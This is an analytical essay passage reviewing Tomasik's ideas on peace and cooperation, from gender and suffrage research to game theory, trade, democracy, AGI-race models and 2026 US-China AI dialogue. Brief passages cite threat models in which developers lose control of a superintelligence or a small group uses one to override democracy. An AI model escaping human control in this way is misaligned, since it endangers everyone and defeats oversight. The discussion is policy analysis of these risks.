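An experiment supports his doubt. Chaudoin, Hummel and Park (2024), in *Elections, War, and Gender*, recruited 162 people for an online game in which players spent resources to win contests, first alone and then as elected leaders of groups. Women spent less than men when they played alone. But the women who ran for leader were especially keen to win, and those who were elected spent more than the elected men. The players were anonymous, so pressure to disprove stereotypes about women is unlikely to explain the difference. The authors suggest that running for office is harder on women in real life, which discourages all but the most determined. A small-stakes game can show that this kind of selection happens, but not how strongly it affects decisions about war.

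Real leaders also face the stereotypes that the game removed. Schwartz and Blair (2024) argue that discrimination gives women in office strong political incentives to act as "iron ladies". Omelicheva and Carter (2024) find that stereotypes can make disputes escalate when a man leads one country and a woman leads the other, but that this effect weakens when women lead both. If so, a few female leaders might not bring peace, even if many would make the world calmer.

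Monarchs offer another test, since they didn't have to win elections. Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish compared European queens and kings from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. To separate the effect of a ruler's sex from the circumstances that put her on the throne, they used accidents of birth, such as whether an earlier monarch's first child was a boy. States ruled by queens took part in more wars than states ruled by kings. Rivals attacked unmarried queens more often than unmarried kings. Married queens were more likely than married kings to attack others, perhaps because their husbands shared the work of ruling.

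The evidence on women as voters is more encouraging. In *How Women Make the World Safe for Democracy*, Barnhart and Trager (2023) studied military disputes between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2010. Two democracies without women's suffrage were more than three times as likely to threaten or use force against each other as two democracies with it. Countries were 20 percent less likely to initiate conflict in the 20 years after women gained the vote than in the 20 years before. When countries extended the vote only to more men, they became 27 percent more likely to be involved in a dispute. Starting a conflict and becoming involved in one are different measures, but the contrast makes it less likely that a larger electorate alone explains the decline after women gained the vote.

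Suffrage did not prevent the Second World War. A 2024 review of Barnhart and Trager's book, *The Suffragist Peace*, criticizes it for treating women as too uniform and focusing on the United States and Europe. Barnhart and Trager suggest that Neville Chamberlain's belief in women's support may have encouraged him to make the Munich Agreement with Hitler in 1938, so a preference for peace may not always lead to good compromises. The evidence supports Tomasik's modest aim of empowering women in general better than it supports Pearce's plan to choose only women as leaders.

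### Learning game theory

Tomasik worries that game theory could weaken cooperation, partly because Greene observed that people in a public-goods game (a prisoner's dilemma with several players) cooperate by instinct but stop when they become more calculating.

Greene had tested the idea with David Rand and Martin Nowak in 2012. In one experiment, each of four players received $4 and could put any amount into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally. If everyone gave everything, each player finished with $8. If one player kept her $4 while the others gave theirs, she finished with $10 and the others finished with $6 each. Some players had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Among those who followed the timing rule, the hurried players gave about 15 percentage points more of their money.

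But many of the hurried players missed the deadline, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Because slow deciders tend to give less, this could make the hurried group look more generous than it was. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. With everyone included, the hurried group gave 0.37 points less, essentially no difference. With people who broke the timing rule excluded, the hurried group gave about 10 points more, consistent with the suspected bias.

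The replication is inconclusive because two-thirds of the hurried group took too long and so weren't really under time pressure. Rand's 2016 analysis of 51 studies, which encouraged intuition or reflection in various ways, did find more cooperation among intuitive players when selfishness was always more profitable. These experiments compared intuitive and reflective decisions, and none taught anyone game theory, so they provide only indirect evidence about Tomasik's worry.

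He replies that people who understand a game can change it. In the $4 game, a player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar she puts in. Suppose the four players agree to pay a bonus of 80 cents for every dollar anyone contributes, and split the cost equally. A contributor then gets back $1.10 for each dollar, after paying her share of the bonus. If everyone gives everything, each player still finishes with $8, but a player who gives nothing while the others give everything finishes with only $7.60.

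Changing how players feel about each other can have the same effect. Under the original rules, a dollar in the pot gives each of the other three players 50 cents. A player who values the others' money more than a third as much as her own will contribute without a bonus. Otherwise the players need a way to collect from anyone who refuses to pay.

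## Changing incentives: openness, democracy, trade and global governance

Players who can't fine someone for defecting can still warn others. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, defecting has no later consequences if nobody else finds out. Tomasik suggests giving everyone a "karma" score, which others raise or lower according to how that person treats them. Future partners could look it up. At the one-off fair for the Emacs and Vi clubs, each club scored 10 points more by working on its own booth than by publicizing the whole fair. A club would do better to publicize the fair if working on its own booth lost it goodwill worth more than 10 points elsewhere.

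Websites such as Slashdot and Quora already had reputation scores when Tomasik wrote, and he mentions the writer David Brin's idea that digital glasses could display them when people meet. A good reputation has market value. In a 2006 study, Paul Resnick and colleagues sold matched lots of vintage postcards on eBay, and buyers paid about 8 percent more to an established dealer's account than to new ones. But people can also lower a score out of spite. Some eBay sellers answered negative ratings with negative ratings of their own, and in 2008 the company stopped sellers from giving them to buyers.

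Tomasik thinks openness is probably even more important for governments, since it makes arms treaties easier to enforce. He cites a paradox that the economist Thomas Schelling took from the physicist Leó Szilárd. A government that isn't planning a surprise attack has trouble proving it, because its enemy won't take its word. But the enemy will believe its own spies, so the government might do better to give them immunity than to prosecute them.

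The same openness could help a government control its own citizens. Tomasik accepts some surveillance as unavoidable because he agrees with Brin that people need safety before they can have privacy. To prevent authoritarianism, he relies on what Brin calls sousveillance, in which citizens watch the officials who watch them. He also hopes that people will stop making a fuss about each other's harmless private behavior, so that exposure does less damage. But sousveillance works only if courts, voters or the press can punish the officials whom citizens catch, and an authoritarian government can stop all three from doing so.

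### When information raises the risk

Tomasik claims that rivals are more prone to conflict when they lack information, and that with perfect information they usually do best to compromise. Perfect information would remove the private information that Fearon blames for some wars. Tomasik's one reservation is that more knowledge in general also brings dangers sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate.

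*Racing to the Precipice*, a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives another reason for caution. Tomasik cites it in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), but only for the point that racing teams neglect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

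A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The leader therefore chooses very little safety in a close race.

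If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses μ/(ne), again up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c/(1 + (n − 1)e). For two teams, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | High enmity, large differences (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, small differences (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
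| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the first case, the more the teams know, the more likely disaster is. In the second, teams that know only their own strength are in more danger than teams that also know their rival's. Real developers know a good deal about their own systems, so the last two rows are the relevant ones, and they show that learning about a rival can raise or lower the risk. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager likewise find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that information about capabilities doesn't always increase the risk.

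Lower enmity makes teams choose more safety under all three conditions, which supports Tomasik's interest in moral blending. The model leaves out agreements between the teams. If rivals could see how much safety each was providing, they could promise to maintain it and notice if someone broke the promise. This information would probably help compromise more than knowing who is ahead.

### Democracy

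Tomasik thinks democracy lets people who dislike a policy fight it peacefully instead of violently. Elections and legislatures also show how factions can reach and maintain compromises, and they bring together information from many parts of society. These benefits depend on the rule of law. On relations between countries, he cites the theory that democratic leaders must give more weight to public goods, including peace, than autocrats do.

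Researchers have long observed that democracies rarely fight each other, but a hidden factor might cause both democracy and peace. Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) calculated that, to account for the link, such a factor would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs of countries. By their measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. This makes a hidden cause unlikely, though it doesn't show how democracy produces peace.

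In an experiment, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) asked American and British adults whether they would support a military strike on a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support was more than 10 percentage points lower when respondents were told the country was a democracy. They found democracies less threatening and were more likely to think it immoral to attack them. This is some evidence that the public's view of the enemy matters, in addition to leaders' need to provide public goods.

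The evidence is strongest for pairs of democracies, so it offers little reassurance about a race between the United States and China.

### Trade

Tomasik expects trade to prevent wars because trading countries depend on each other and because people come to care about those they trade with. He repeats an example from Jon Huntsman, a former US ambassador to China. Utah farmers sell alfalfa to China, which for them has gone "from enemy to customer".

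The historian Margaret MacMillan disagrees. She suggests that globalization can increase localism and hostility to foreigners, and that this may have contributed to the First World War. At the very least, growing interdependence didn't prevent that war. Tomasik guesses that any such backlash is temporary and that trade makes people more tolerant in the long run.

*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, identifies a different problem. Trade with one country makes war with it more expensive, but trade with everyone else makes that country easier to replace. Suppose a war would end trade worth $10 billion to one side. If that side could recover $8 billion by trading more with other partners, the war would cost it only $2 billion in lost trade.

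The three economists tested this with data on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. Because conflict also reduces trade, they used several methods, including instrumental variables, to isolate trade's effect on conflict. Two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they were more open to trade with the rest of the world. The effects were largest between countries close to each other. Tomasik's general recommendation of trade is therefore too broad. Trade can help prevent a particular war only if the two likely opponents trade with each other and would find each other hard to replace as trading partners.

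Governments now often try to become less dependent on their rivals. Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig examine this policy of "de-risking" in *The Fragmentation Paradox*. It reduces the economic damage if war comes, but it also removes one of the reasons to avoid war. In November 2026, the United States and China were negotiating tariff cuts on some $30 billion of non-strategic imports from each other, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States didn't want to decouple from China: "We just need to de-risk."

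### World government and smaller steps

Trade does not deter a ruler who expects to gain more from winning a war than from commerce. Tomasik ultimately hopes for a world government that could enforce bargains between nations, much as Thomas Hobbes wanted a sovereign to end the war of all against all.

A bad world government would have no rivals to restrain it, and its opponents would have no other country to flee to. The physicist Mark Gubrud, whom Tomasik quotes, warns that a world government "could become a global tyranny". Gubrud would prefer nations to develop international laws by agreement and keep their own local laws, but also to accept intrusive arms inspections. How a world government began would matter a great deal to a weak faction, such as people who put reducing suffering first. They might get some protections written into a union that nations formed by agreement, but a conqueror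 would have no obligation to protect them.

As a more modest approach, Tomasik lists three aids to cooperation from the political scientist Robert Keohane:

- clear rules, with monitoring and agreed punishments for breaking them;
- permanent institutions, which make each new bargain easier once they exist, as earlier rounds of the GATT trade agreements helped later ones;
- assurances that the parties will go on dealing with each other.

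An AGI race makes the third condition the hardest to provide, because the winner might never need the loser's cooperation again. Permanent institutions are easier to set up early, while neither side knows who will win. Monitoring depends on what inspectors can see, and the history of arms control is discouraging on this point.

Tomasik reports much of that history himself. In 1986, Ted Greenwood found that no arms agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could develop. Limits on warheads per missile may have held back some Soviet programs. Greenwood later considered the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it banned one use of a known technology and didn't stop new development. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. The legal scholar John McGinnis thought a global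 agreement on AI weapons would fail for the same reasons as nuclear disarmament, since the weapons bring power and prestige and no international body could verify a ban.

Against this, Tomasik points to bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The biological weapons ban is a poor model for AGI because the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program for years after joining it.

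### Two models of an AGI race

Whether an agreement on AGI needs strict enforcement depends partly on what each side would gain by cheating. The first table uses the payoffs from Tomasik's race between the ecologists and the welfarists. Each cell gives A's result, then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the deal | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| A races | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

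In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, should be modeled as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They reject the model in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
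|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Winning alone is worth little here because a race carries three risks. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner decisive military superiority. A rival with nuclear weapons might then attack the project before it was finished. The developers might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions, so a US victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

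Two outcomes are stable in this game, both sides holding back and both sides racing, because neither side wants to hold back or race alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. Even quite unreliable verification could therefore be enough. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, however, the chance would have to be greater than one in two. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again.

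The two models therefore disagree mainly about how good it would be to win. Katzke and Futerman admit that a state can have reason to race even when it sees the danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build first. A treaty that cut the second chance below 10 percent would reverse the decision. But leaders who feel sure they can control the technology will still want to win, and a trust dilemma gives them no reason to change their minds about the risk.

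### Verifying an agreement

Arms control is rare even when it would save both sides money. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, blame a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their side plan an attack. This limits Szilárd's idea, because a spy who can prove that a country isn't preparing to attack may also learn how to defeat it.

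Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't deeply integrated into the rest of society. General AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see, and nobody would yet depend on its product. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

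Another difficulty is that companies now train their most capable models for ordinary customers as well as for governments, so an inspector might not be able to tell the next commercial product from an attempt to build superintelligence. An agreement could avoid this problem by limiting all training above a certain size, but governments would find such an agreement harder to accept because it would restrict the civilian uses that make AI valuable.

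In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check such limits, including security features in AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programs. Using several would reduce the damage if one failed. But they caution that many of the necessary technologies still have to be built and tested against attacks, and that without safeguards, governments could abuse them.

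### The race in 2026

Tomasik thought there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first. He expected the US military to take over the work at Google or Facebook eventually, if it wasn't already secretly ahead of them. Private developers might avoid a takeover only if AI advanced unexpectedly fast, they kept their work hidden, or they moved to a country that would protect them.

In late 2026, private companies lead, and they work openly in countries whose governments know what they are building. Governments influence them, for example through controls on chips, but have not taken over. Tomasik's expectation could still prove right in the long run. He also thought that a race between governments might be better than one among a dozen private developers, who would find it harder to compromise. Governments that understood the danger could at least stop private work for a time.

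The companies have shown some restraint on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

Tomasik suggested that educating the general public might be worthwhile because the people who build AGI might be born 50 years later, and parents, teachers and television could shape their values. That timing looks less plausible now that companies are already trying to build AGI, and his other recommendation, to reach the designers and the military and corporate leaders who fund them, looks more urgent.

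The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start a new round of discussions on AI safety. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former US officials valued these discussions for what Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses. That gives Beijing a reason to reveal less, so transparency again conflicts with security. The first session took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

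Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An alert channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but it relies on each country to report its own failures, so it can't verify that either country is complying with a limit on development.

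The next exchange was due in November. Before then, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This could address Bostrom's worry that rivals in a race won't share what they learn about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that rivals also keep their capability advances secret, which slows everyone down, so he couldn't tell whether secrecy made the outcome worse overall. Testing methods are a promising place to start because sharing them can improve safety without necessarily helping a rival build a stronger system.

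Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favored "minimum guardrails" but hadn't defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne doesn't mention a separate session of the officials' dialogue, so it is unclear from its account whether the planned exchange of testing methods took place.

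Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies still needed to keep their lead. The agreement resembles those in Greenwood's survey because it restricts one use of AI while leaving both countries free to develop the technology. Keohane's other aids are more developed. The dialogue gives officials a starting point for the next negotiation, and Trump and Xi planned to meet in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting in a year.
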